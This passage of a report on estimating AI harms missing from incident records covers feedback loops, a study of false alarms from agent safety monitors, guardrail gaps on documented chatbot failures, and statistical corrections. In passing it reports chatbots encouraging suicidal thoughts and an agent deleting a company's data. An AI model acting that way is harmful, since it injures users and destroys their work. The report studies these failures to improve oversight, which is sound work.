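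Contraction depends on differences between judges, so it doesn't work for a safety rule that blocks the same action for every user. Another approach is to assume the worst about any case that all decision-makers reject, which for an agent would mean labelling an action harmful if every reviewer refuses it. This is reasonable for a command that wipes a disk, but any mistake the reviewers share would become permanent. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in missing labels depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

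Unlike courts, developers can run a blocked command on a copy of the system and inspect the result. This would show which files a deletion removes, but not always whether anyone would have needed them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty in testing AI systems for medicine, finance and criminal justice, where the available data come from the decisions that the new system is supposed to improve.

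### When monitoring follows past records

When nobody examines an action, the harm it causes goes unlabeled, and the lack of labels becomes a reason not to look. The best-known example is predictive policing, in which a program uses past crime data to decide where to send police.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the algorithm of PredPol, a predictive policing program, to drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, recorded in 2010. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggest that both groups use drugs at similar rates. Police find most drug crime by looking for it, so the data partly reflected where they had looked before.

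This was a simulation, and The Markup (2021) notes that the researchers did not have predictions that any police force had used. Some readers objected that PredPol learns from crime reports rather than arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) examined what happens when police keep acting on a model's crime predictions. In its simulation, PredPol's model learned each day from the previous 180 days of incidents, and more police went to the areas where it predicted more crime. The crimes they found there entered the next day's data. The predictions drifted away from the true crime rates, which the researchers had set from estimates of drug use. In a simplified version of the model, the predictions converged on the true rates once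 the researchers corrected for how likely police were to be in each area.

The same could happen to a team that reviews an agent's actions. Suppose shell commands and spreadsheet edits each do harm in 2% of uses, and the record starts with three harmful shell commands and two harmful edits. Each week the team examines 1,000 actions of whichever kind has more recorded harms, and it recognises every harm it sees. It will therefore examine only shell commands and find 20 harms a week. After ten weeks the record will contain 203 harmful shell commands and two harmful edits, although the two kinds of action are equally likely to do harm.

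User complaints could slow this process because they can come from areas the team is not checking. They help least with harms that users do not notice, which is where a review team is most useful.

### Finding the false alarms

A safety monitor that raises too many alarms pressures developers to add exceptions. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 510 alarms from four combinations of three monitors and two benchmarks, and found that 239 were false. The share of false alarms ranged from 39.4% to 57.9% across the combinations. They also cite research showing that repeated false warnings make people less willing to respond to later ones. If users start approving everything, the labels taken from their feedback get worse as alarms increase.

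The researchers wanted to rank the alarms so that human reviewers would see the likely false ones first. The monitors' own risk scores were useless for this, since 12 of the 27 alarms they ranked least risky were false, about as many as a random choice would give.

Yan and colleagues therefore treated the task as positive-unlabeled learning, but with safety as the positive class. For each combination, the known positives were 40 sessions that the monitor had accepted and that were verified as safe. The unlabeled cases were the alarms, which included both real dangers and safe sessions that the monitor had wrongly flagged.

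The monitor's decisions make this harder than the usual problem. The researchers want to find safe examples that the monitor rejected, but all the known safe examples are ones it accepted. Reweighting the known examples cannot fix this, just as it cannot fix the absence of harms that never reach an incident record. A model that learned only to recognise sessions like the known safe ones would tend to repeat the monitor's mistakes.

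The method adjusts the safe examples to look more like sessions near the monitor's decision boundary. It also penalises the model less for rating an alarm as safe if the alarm is plausibly safe. It then combines the rankings of several models and refines the result using similarities between cases. Of the 27 alarms it ranked first, an average of 22.7 were false, compared with 17 for the best existing method. It found 65 false alarms among the first 104, compared with about 49 expected from a random order.

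On a larger set of 4,054 alarms from another benchmark, 94 of the roughly 200 alarms that the method ranked first were false, compared with 66 for the same competing method. Yan and colleagues intend the ranking only to guide human review and leave the monitor's decisions unchanged. A developer who used it to dismiss those top-ranked alarms automatically would have dismissed about 100 real ones.

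The method also depends on the examples labeled safe actually being safe. The experiments used verified examples, but the paper suggests that sessions a monitor confidently accepts are also reliable, because monitors tend to be cautious. That is doubtful for harms that are hard to notice. If a monitor never flags a certain kind of data leak, sessions with that leak could enter the safe set, and the model would then rank similar alarms as more likely to be mistaken.

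### Testing guardrails on documented failures

A developer can use past incidents to test existing rules instead of learning new ones from them. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other public sources. They kept 68 in which a chatbot had misbehaved and enough of the conversation was public. They wrote a safe version of each by correcting the chatbot's replies, then ran ten moderation systems on the original and corrected conversations.

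| System | Unsafe conversations flagged (of 68) | Safe versions flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 | 8 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o with a list of hazards | 61 | 5 |

The first five are among the ten moderation systems, and GPT-4o is a general-purpose model that the researchers added for comparison. LLM Guard caught the most among the ten but also flagged about half of the safe versions. (The paper gives its false positive rate as 40%, which is actually the share of its flags that were wrong.)

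The misses are good evidence that these guardrails had real gaps, since each one is an actual failure that the system did not flag. Part of the gap exists because the guardrails were built for a different purpose. More than a third of the incidents the researchers reviewed involved misinformation, and a filter for abusive language cannot check facts.

The hits are weaker evidence because GPT-4o's list of hazards came from the same incidents that the researchers then used as a test, and GPT-4o had also drafted the safe versions. Its score may therefore overstate how well it would do on new kinds of failure. Le Jeune and colleagues advise against using the collection as a quantitative benchmark because it has only 68 cases.

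The 68 cases also include only incidents that became public. Almost 90% of them mainly damaged the reputation of the company that ran the chatbot, which the researchers attribute partly to their reliance on public reports. If a chatbot gives thousands of people slightly wrong tax advice, the company's reputation may not suffer and the error may never be reported, so a guardrail that flags all 68 conversations could still miss it.

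### Whether annotators and staged cases fill the gaps

Developers can reply that they do not have to rely on users' flags, because they can write synthetic cases, pay annotators to label traces, and hire red teams to attack a system and find its weaknesses. Ma and colleagues expect AutoSpec to use traces from red teams as further counterexamples.

Annotators would correct many of the labels that hurried users get wrong, because they examine cases that nobody complained about and have no work of their own waiting for approval. But they can judge only what the log contains, so adding a second or third annotator would not recover missing information. In the example of the temporary files, all 40 deletions might look identical because the log does not record that four of the files were the only copies.

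Staged cases solve that problem because their designers know what could be lost. A tester could put the only copy of a draft in a temporary folder, ask an agent to free up disk space, and check whether the draft survives. AutoSpec would then have the counterexample that the real log lacked. It might still have no predicate that distinguishes the draft from other temporary files, but Ma and colleagues note that a mistake AutoSpec cannot fix shows developers where they need a new predicate.

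This works only if somebody thinks of the test, and a rule based on one imagined case may be too narrow. When Xiao and colleagues had a language model write the checks for AIR, some were too specific. For example, a check for a metal fork in a microwave may miss other dangerous objects. For coding agents, the model's checks detected 85% of incidents, while developers' checks detected 96%.

Staged cases also contain far more harm than ordinary use. In AutoSpec's robot data, 52 of 100 traces were unsafe, and the final rules wrongly flagged four of the 48 safe ones. If only one trace in 100 were unsafe, rules with the same error rates would flag about 94 unsafe traces and 825 safe ones in every 10,000. Precision would fall from 0.925 to about 0.10. Users would face many more false alarms than expected from the test, and developers would have more reason to add exceptions.

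A staged case also can't establish how often a harm occurs. The test with the draft would show that deleting temporary files can destroy work, but not whether this happens in four deletions out of 40 or four out of 40,000. The exception might be a mistake at the first rate but worth keeping despite the lost work at the second. Someone would have to estimate the rate from a random sample of real deletions, including those nobody complained about.

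## Estimating and correcting for what is missing

Reviewing a random sample is one of several ways to estimate how much harm a record misses. Behaviour B, the invented data leak, can be used to test all of them because the true number of harms is known. An agent does B 10,000 times, 500 of those uses cause harm, and 20 of the harms are recorded. A developer sees only the 10,000 uses and the 20 recorded harms.

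### Weighting the recorded harms

A developer who knows that B's recording propensity is 0.04 can count each of its 20 recorded harms as 25, which gives the true total of 500. The experiments with hidden labels used this correction, which statisticians call inverse propensity weighting. To train a classifier this way, Bekker and colleagues enter each recorded harm twice, once as a harmful example with a weight of 1/e, where e is the recording propensity, and once as a harmless example with a weight of 1 − 1/e. For B these weights are 25 and −24, so the harmful examples have a total weight of 20 × 25 = 500 and the harmless ones 9,980 − 20 × 24 = 9,500, as they would with a complete record.

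The result depends directly on the assumed propensity. A developer who assumed 0.08 would estimate 250 harms, and one who assumed 0.02 would estimate 1,000. Even if the propensity is right, chance adds error. If the agent did B another 10,000 times and again caused 500 harms, the record would usually gain between 11 and 29 of them, giving an estimate between about 285 and 715. For the conspicuous behaviour A, with 100 harms and a propensity of 0.6, the same calculation gives a range of 84 to 116. The method is least precise for quiet harms, where the correction matters most.

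Developers rarely know the propensity, so they may use an estimate from another field. Mengesha and colleagues do this for investment scams that use deepfakes. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025 about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that it associates with AI-generated media. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a local organisation that handles consumer complaints. Multiplying the complaints by about 20 gives an estimated 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

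Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence in these totals as low, partly because nobody knows how many of the complaints involved deepfakes. The borrowed rate may also be wrong for this crime. The 2024 complaints reported losses of $5.8 billion, or about $138,000 each, and people who lose that much are probably more likely to complain than the average victim of consumer fraud. If 20% of victims complained, the 2024 total would be 210,000.

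A developer can also avoid estimating a propensity by using separate data on which cases people examined, as Kato and colleagues propose. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the true rate and repeatedly uses its latest estimate to fill in the unexamined cases. B's recorded rate is 0.2%. If reviewers examined 4% of its uses, each new estimate is 0.2% plus 96% of the previous one. If the first guess is zero, the next estimates are 0.2%, 0.39% and 0.58%, and they eventually settle at 5%, the true rate.

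This overstates the total if reviewers mostly examine actions that look suspicious. If they examined 4% of the harmful uses but only 2% of all uses, the estimates would settle at 10%, or 1,000 harms.

### Auditing a random sample

Reviewers can avoid that problem by choosing cases at random. Suppose they draw 400 of the 9,980 unrecorded uses of B, examine each, and find that 19 did harm. That is 4.75% of the sample, which implies 474 harms among the 9,980. Adding the 20 recorded harms gives an estimate of 494.

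The 95% interval, calculated with Wilson's formula for proportions, runs from about 325 to 750. Halving its width would take about four times as many reviews. The developer can also use the audit to estimate B's recording propensity, 20/494 or about 4%, and use that estimate to weight later records of the same kind.

Even a wide interval can be enough to choose between rules. Suppose the reviewers also examine 400 unrecorded uses of A and find that two did harm. The estimate for A is then about 110 harms, with an interval from about 75 to 240. This interval is entirely below the one for B, so 800 reviews would be enough to reverse the incorrect ranking obtained from the record alone.

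Unlike weighting, an audit can also reveal harms with a recording propensity of zero. Behaviour C did harm in 2,000 of its 10,000 uses but never entered the record. A review of 15 randomly chosen uses would have a 96% chance of including at least one harmful case.

The developer can sample some kinds of cases more heavily than others, as long as the developer sets each case's chance of selection. Suppose 1,000 of the unrecorded uses of B contacted an unfamiliar server, and these account for 400 of the 480 missing harms. Reviewing 200 of these uses and 200 of the others, then scaling up the harms found in each group separately, would reduce the standard error by about a third compared with 400 reviews spread evenly. The developer knows these selection probabilities exactly because it chose them, which is not true of a recording propensity.

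Ruling out low rates of harm takes far more reviews. If a harm occurs at rate p, the chance of finding none in n random cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. A developer who reviews 300 cases and finds no harm can rule out rates above about 1%, but not a rate of 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reviews, or 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

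These calculations assume that reviewers recognise harm when they see it. If they recognise only half of B's unrecorded harms, the audit will on average give an estimate of 260 instead of 500. A larger sample won't correct this error, though it will make the estimate look more precise. The rule of three depends on the same assumption. If reviewers recognise one harm in ten, finding none in 30,000 cases rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. If the log doesn't show who can read the server to which an agent copied a file, reviewers may recognise none of the leaks, and a clean audit would then be no evidence that there were none.

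Reviewers can also see harm where there is none. If they misjudge 2% of the harmless uses of B, they will add about 190 false harms to the estimate. Such errors are plausible because experts often disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated chatbot answers to people in distress agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. The hospital researchers Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues cite a finding that estimates from patient records depend heavily on how much agreement and confidence researchers require of their reviewers. A developer can measure how often reviewers miss real harm and how often they report false harm by mixing staged harmful and harmless cases into the audit.

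### Comparing two lists

If a developer has two separate lists of harms, such as user complaints and alerts from a monitor, the overlap between them gives some indication of how many harms are on neither. Suppose the lists contain n₁ and n₂ harms, with m on both. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first, m/n₂, estimates the share of all harms on the first. The estimated total is then

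N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

This is the simplest form of capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

The Dutch hospital study allows a rare test of the method, because reviewers also searched the patients' records and found 498 injuries from care. Staff had reported ten of these and patients nine, with one on both lists. The estimate is 10 × 9 / 1 = 90, less than a fifth of the number the reviewers found. A common correction for small samples adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives 11 × 10 / 2 − 1 = 54, even further from the reviewers' count.

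Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues also give a figure of 14 events reported by patients, which would raise the estimate to 140. But the 14 counts an event once for every complaint or claims system that contained it. Six events were in only one system, one was in two, and two were in three, making 14 entries for nine events.

The main problem is that only one event appears on both lists. The formula gives 90 with one shared event, 45 with two, and no finite answer with none, so it could not have given an answer near 498 whatever the hospitals' staff and patients had done. If the lists were independent and there were 498 events, the expected overlap would be 0.18 events, and the chance of at least one shared event would be about 17%. The shared event could therefore be a coincidence, and the test does not show whether the lists were independent.

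The reports from staff and patients may well not have been independent. If some injuries are more obvious than others, both groups will tend to report the obvious ones, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. If one report makes another less likely, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. For example, a doctor who reports an injury may also explain it to the patient, who then sees no need to complain. The estimate would also be too high if staff and patients noticed different kinds of event. The Dutch data show some sign of this. The events patients reported were more severe on average than those staff reported, though the difference was not statistically significant.

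A longer list would not account for harms that neither list can contain. Suppose 50 of B's 500 harms leave a visible trace, and complaints and alerts each pick up 40% of those 50 but none of the other 450. Each list will contain 20 harms, and if the lists are independent for the visible harms, they will have eight in common. The estimate is 20 × 20 / 8 = 50, which is the correct number of visible harms but a tenth of the total. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some kinds of dependence between them, but they still have no information about harms that could not appear on any list.

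This method is poorly suited to public AI incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on many of the same sources, mostly news reports. A widely reported incident will probably be in both and an unreported one in neither, so the estimate would be too low.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

The methods so far produce a single estimate by making an assumption about the cases that nobody examined. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends first calculating the range of answers that the data allow without any such assumption. The true harm rate is the average of the rates in the examined and unexamined cases, weighted by the number of each. The unexamined rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so using those two extremes gives the lowest and highest possible overall harm rates.

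For B, the number of harms could be anywhere from 20 to 10,000 based on the record alone. The table shows how this range changes when reviewers examine another 400 uses and find 19 harms, depending on what the developer can assume about how the reviewers chose those uses.

| Assumption about the 400 reviewed uses | Possible harms from B |
|---|---|
| None | 39 to 9,619 |
| Reviewers chose uses at least as risky as the rest | 39 to 494 |
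| Reviewers chose uses at random | About 325 to 750 (95% interval) |

Without an assumption, the 400 reviews narrow the range by exactly 400, since they settle only the reviewed cases. An audit narrows it much more because random selection justifies applying the sample's harm rate to the rest. The middle row is useful when reviewers have already picked out suspicious cases. The harm rate among the remaining 9,580 uses is then no higher than the rate among the reviewed cases, which gives an upper limit but hardly raises the lower one.

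Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used the same reasoning early in the pandemic. By 6 April 2020, New York had tested about 1.7% of its population, so the test results alone gave almost no information about how many people had been infected. Manski and Molinari assumed that tested people were at least as likely to be infected as untested people, because tests mostly went to those with symptoms or known contacts. They also assumed that between 10% and 40% of those who tested negative were infected. Under these assumptions, the infection rate was between 0.8% and 64.5%.

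That range is wide, but it can still rule out some conclusions. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died, but Manski and Molinari's bounds put the death rate among all infected people at no more than 8.6%. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) narrows the bounds by instead limiting how often tests miss an infection and how selective testing is. Its lower bound on the death rate ruled out the claim that COVID-19 was no deadlier than flu.

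A developer could similarly set limits on the recording propensity. If B's propensity is between 0.02 and 0.2, its 20 recorded harms imply between 100 and 1,000 actual harms. If A's is between 0.4 and 1, its 60 recorded harms imply between 60 and 150. The ranges overlap, so these assumptions don't establish which behaviour does more harm, but they do show that the record's ranking is unreliable.

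Many statisticians find such ranges too wide to be useful. William Cochran, an expert on surveys, proposed worst-case bounds for missing answers in the 1950s but abandoned them for this reason, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Manski replies that a wide range is an honest statement of what the data can support. Researchers can narrow the range with stronger assumptions, but each makes the conclusion less credible. He especially criticises the common assumption that data are "missing at random", which he considers rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. For an agent's log, that assumption would mean that unexamined actions were no more or less harmful than examined ones.

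Developers can still reach a decision when the bounds are wide. Manski favours minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice, or regret, is smallest. Suppose that blocking B loses 1 unit of convenience per use, or 10,000 in total, and that each harm is as bad as losing 50 units. Blocking is worthwhile if B causes more than 200 harms. If B causes 100, a developer who blocks it gives up 10,000 units to prevent a loss of 5,000, a regret of 5,000. If B causes 1,000, a developer who allows it loses 50,000 units to save 10,000, a regret of 40,000. Blocking has the smaller worst-case regret, so the criterion favours it even though the range for B includes values at which blocking would be a mistake.

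### What the E-value does not cover

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose using Manski's bounds with AI incident databases. They ask how much more often an AI system's failures lead to harm when it runs with less human oversight. Because the databases favour highly visible incidents, comparing more and less automated systems could be misleading. They write that the true difference lies in a range that widens as the share of unreported incidents grows, but they give no formula for that range and do not apply the idea to any data.

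They also recommend a summary measure called the E-value. If harm is RR times as common in highly automated systems as in others, the E-value is

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio (RR) of 3, the E-value is about 5.4, which means that a hidden factor could explain the whole difference only if its links with both automation and harm had risk ratios of at least 5.4. For example, badly managed companies might automate more and also cause more harm for other reasons. This problem, called confounding, would remain even if the database contained every incident. The E-value as Srivastava and Sah describe it therefore doesn't measure selection bias, although they present it in a section on that subject.

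Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, developed a separate measure for studies that include only part of a population. It concerns a hidden factor that is related both to the outcome and to who gets into the study. Four risk ratios describe these relationships, two for people exposed to the suspected cause and two for people who were not. If all four are equal, each must be at least

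√RR + √(RR − √RR)

to explain the result away. For an RR of 3 this is about 2.9, so selection could explain the result with weaker relationships than the ordinary E-value suggests, though it would take four of them. Under some extra assumptions the two formulas are identical, but the risk ratios still describe different relationships.

Smith and VanderWeele's main example is a Brazilian study in which mothers of babies with microcephaly, an abnormally small head, had 73 times the odds of Zika infection. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. If access to medical care had effects of the size the researchers considered plausible, selection could have inflated the odds ratio by a factor of at most 1.51, so the corrected ratio would be at least 48. To explain the whole association, all four risk ratios would have to be at least 16.6, which is hard to believe.

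Few results from AI incident databases will be that strong, and *SelectionBias* (2023) points out that the required values can be hard to judge. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) provides a combined measure for studies that may have confounding, selection bias and wrong labels at once.

Smith and VanderWeele's formula also fits incident databases badly. It assumes that, once the exposure and the hidden factor are taken into account, the outcome doesn't affect whether a case is recorded, but incident databases record cases because they did harm. The relation used earlier for claims against driverless cars is more direct. The observed ratio equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two recording propensities. An observed ratio of 3 could therefore be entirely due to selection if harms from highly automated systems were three times as likely to be recorded as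 other harms. A gap of that size is easy to imagine, so a developer who relied on the E-value of 5.4 would be too confident in the result.

### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed another approach in the 1970s for outcomes that researchers can see only in a selected group. The standard example is wages, which are observed only for people with jobs. The model has one equation for whether a case is selected and another for its outcome. Each has an error term that stands for everything the data leave out, and the model allows the two errors to be correlated. If they follow a joint normal distribution, the average outcome of the selected cases differs from that of all similar cases by

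ρ × σ × λ,

where ρ is the correlation, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome's error, and λ depends on the share of cases selected.

Suppose reviewers examine 40% of an agent's actions and score each for the damage it did, and that σ is 10 points. At that selection rate, λ is about 0.97. If ρ is 0.5, because reviewers respond to warning signs that are missing from the log, the examined actions will score about 4.8 points higher on average than all actions. If ρ is zero, no correction is necessary.

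To estimate ρ reliably, the developer needs a variable that affects whether reviewers examine an action but not how much damage it does, such as how many reviewers are on duty. If the company schedules more reviewers on days when agents do risky work, staffing is related to damage and the correction fails. Without such a variable, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed normal distribution. Fitting the model also requires outcomes for harmless cases and features for cases nobody examined, so a developer cannot apply it to a database that contains only harms.

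### Chatbots and self-harm

A developer or regulator may care less about total harm than about whether a system is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for judging this, which begins with a monitoring question that specifies a group, an opportunity for harm, a countable harm and a period. The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in two periods and compares their growth. If exposure grows and harm per unit of exposure falls, the researchers call the trend "mitigating", even if total harm is rising. If the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100, they decline to answer.

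The researchers' main case concerns American users who sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to estimate how many of these conversations involved the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. They had a language model search the AI Incident Database for matching entries, then made separate estimates from usage figures.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
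|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 |
| Entries about individual people | 2 | 6 |
| Harms counted from the entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Matching entries rose sixfold, but the harms counted from them rose at least 5,000-fold. Two composite entries account for almost all of that increase in harms. One was about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide. The other was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The statement does not say that a chatbot harmed those users, so counting them as harms confuses exposure to possible harm with harm itself. Three more of the 12 entries described safety tests rather than real users.

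In the usage estimates, however, harmful responses rose by a factor of about 1.7 and relevant conversations by a factor of 3, so the share of these conversations with a harmful response fell from about 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues assign a weight of 59% to a mitigating trend, 10% to an escalating trend and 32% to one that they cannot classify.

If the estimates are roughly right, only about one or two harmful conversations in a million led to a database entry about an individual. This rate is not the probability that a death is recorded, because the entries mostly concern suicides and other severe outcomes, while the estimates include any failure to discourage suicidal thoughts. But it does show that we can learn little about the earlier stages from the database.

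### What OpenAI's figures can support

The usage estimates depend heavily on figures OpenAI published in October 2025. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Mengesha and colleagues give ChatGPT 850 million weekly users in December 2025, so 0.15% is about 1.3 million people a week. They applied that share to every major chatbot and every month of both years, although OpenAI had measured it only on ChatGPT and only near the end of that period.

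The share of people who show signs of suicidal intent is hard to measure because it is so small. Suppose 1,500 people in a million show such signs, and a detector finds 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so the measured share will be 0.23% instead of 0.15%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly.

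The harmful share is even less certain. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, based on OpenAI's tests of successive models. But OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and says that the error rates do not represent average use. The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably too high.

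The trend could still be right. If the error rate in real use were always a tenth of the rate in the tests, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and harm per conversation would fall by the same 45%. The latest step has some support, because OpenAI estimates that undesirable responses about self-harm fell by 65% in real use, close to the assumed 60% fall (from 20% to 8%).

The larger assumed fall, from 60% to 20%, has no such check. In a comparison by clinicians, the October model gave 52% fewer undesirable responses than the older GPT-4o, whereas the assumed drop from 60% to 8% is a fall of 87%. If the harmful share had fallen by only 52% from August onwards, harmful responses in 2025 would total about 5 million, and harm per conversation would still have fallen, but by roughly 30% instead of 45%.

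### Why trends need a stable bias

As with the insurers' incident index, a trend in recorded harm per use is reliable only if the share of harms that get recorded stays the same. Suppose B has 20 recorded harms in 10,000 uses one year and 30 in 20,000 uses the next, so its recorded rate falls by 25%. If the share recorded also falls from 4% to 2%, the true rate rises by 50%.

Mandatory reporting makes a stable propensity to report more plausible. In the US, companies must report certain automated-vehicle crashes to the road-safety regulator. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so incidents per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is uncertain because it depends on Waymo's share of the industry, which the researchers estimated by averaging figures of 49% and 68%. Using either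 figure alone would put the 2025 rate at about 4.4 or 7.5, both below the 2024 rate.

Counts of recorded incidents can change because their sources change. Verizon's annual reports on cyberattacks combine cases from investigators, insurers and police forces, and the contributors vary from year to year. Recorded data breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 from one report to the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches involved organisations of unknown size. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall at large organisations to noise and changes in contributors, and decline to classify the trend.

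OpenAI's figures may also not be comparable over time, because the company expects to keep refining its definitions and methods. If a better detector found twice as many of the relevant conversations, their measured prevalence would double even if users' behaviour had not changed.

The overall propensity can change even when the propensity for each kind of harm stays the same. Suppose agents cause 100 harms of kind A and 100 of kind B in one year, and 60 of the A harms and four of the B harms are recorded. The developer then introduces a rule that halves the harms of kind A, while wider use triples those of kind B. At the same propensities, the next year's record contains 30 harms of kind A and 12 of kind B. Recorded harms fall from 64 to 42, and the developer may credit the new rule, although actual harms rise from 200 to 350.

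## What reporting duties and active searches would add

Correction methods work with whatever the record contains. Lawmakers and developers can also change the record, by requiring companies to report harm or by searching for unreported harm. But extra reports can make the training set more biased. Suppose a new duty raised the recording propensity of A, the conspicuous behaviour, from 0.6 to 0.95 but left the quiet behaviour B at 0.04. The record would then contain 95 harms of kind A and 20 of kind B. A would look almost five times as dangerous as B, up from three times, although B does five times as much harm as A.

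### Which companies must report

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI companies to report incidents. American road-safety regulators have also required reports of automated-vehicle crashes since 2021. The table gives the main terms as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority or the EU's AI Office | Applies since August 2026, but see below |
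| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, security breach or loss of control | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to California's | 72 hours | State authorities | Applies from 2027 |
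| US crash-reporting order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | Crash on a public road | 5 days if serious; otherwise monthly | NHTSA, which publishes the data | Applies since 2021 |

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure also counts, as does a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that companies use for hiring and credit scoring. Models with systemic risk are, roughly, the most capable general-purpose models.

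Article 73 may not bind anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules that define a high-risk system to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Article 73, but until those rules apply, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

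Some systems may never come under the reporting duty. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market only if the provider substantially modifies it. Selling one unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same model if the design stays the same. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A developer who learned from Article 73 reports would therefore see mostly newer systems, even if older ones did as much harm.

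Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendments did not defer the duties on general-purpose models, which include those in Article 55. But Article 55 applies only to the company that provides the model, so companies deploying someone else's model have no such duty, as Mengesha and colleagues point out.

None of these laws would clearly have added the PocketOS deletion to a record. Coding agents are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The model's provider might have had to report the deletion under Article 55 if the loss counted as serious harm to property, but Railway recovered the data. The two state laws target far larger harms.

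### What a duty would add, and what it would still miss

Article 73 could help most with harms like the credit-scoring case, which must pass six filters to reach a public database. At the invented pass rates, nine of every 1,000 such harms would reach one. If every provider complied, the duty would remove the last three filters (disclosure, capture and scope), and 120 of the 1,000 would reach an authority. The other 880 would still be missing because nobody detected them, nobody connected them to the model, or nobody kept a record.

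A reporting duty cannot remove those earlier filters, because the deadline starts only when the provider knows about the incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. A company that never compares its refusals by postcode will have nothing to report. One that does and finds a pattern takes on paperwork and a possible investigation, so a reporting duty can discourage companies from checking if they are not required to check.

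Article 73 of the AI Act also leaves out some harms. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers of AI medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights under this article. They report injuries and deaths through the separate system for medical devices. A developer with only the Article 73 reports would find cases where diagnostic software discriminated against patients, but not cases where it missed a cancer.

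Even a small change in a reporting threshold can look like a change in safety. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of minor automated-vehicle crashes with damage of $1,000 or less. The new threshold could explain part of the fall in reported incidents per mile between 2024 and 2025.

That order is also the only one of the five whose individual reports the public can count. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under Articles 73 and 55 go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. The state laws don't require individual reports to be published either, though California's emergency office must give the legislature anonymised totals each year from 2027. Those totals could show that incidents are rising, but a developer cannot train a classifier on them.

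Secrecy can also limit what others learn from investigations. The amended Act lets the AI Office inspect companies that build both a model and the system based on it, and order them to preserve their data. The office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so it could hold the best evidence about a failure while other developers repeat the same failure.

### The dispute over escaped agents

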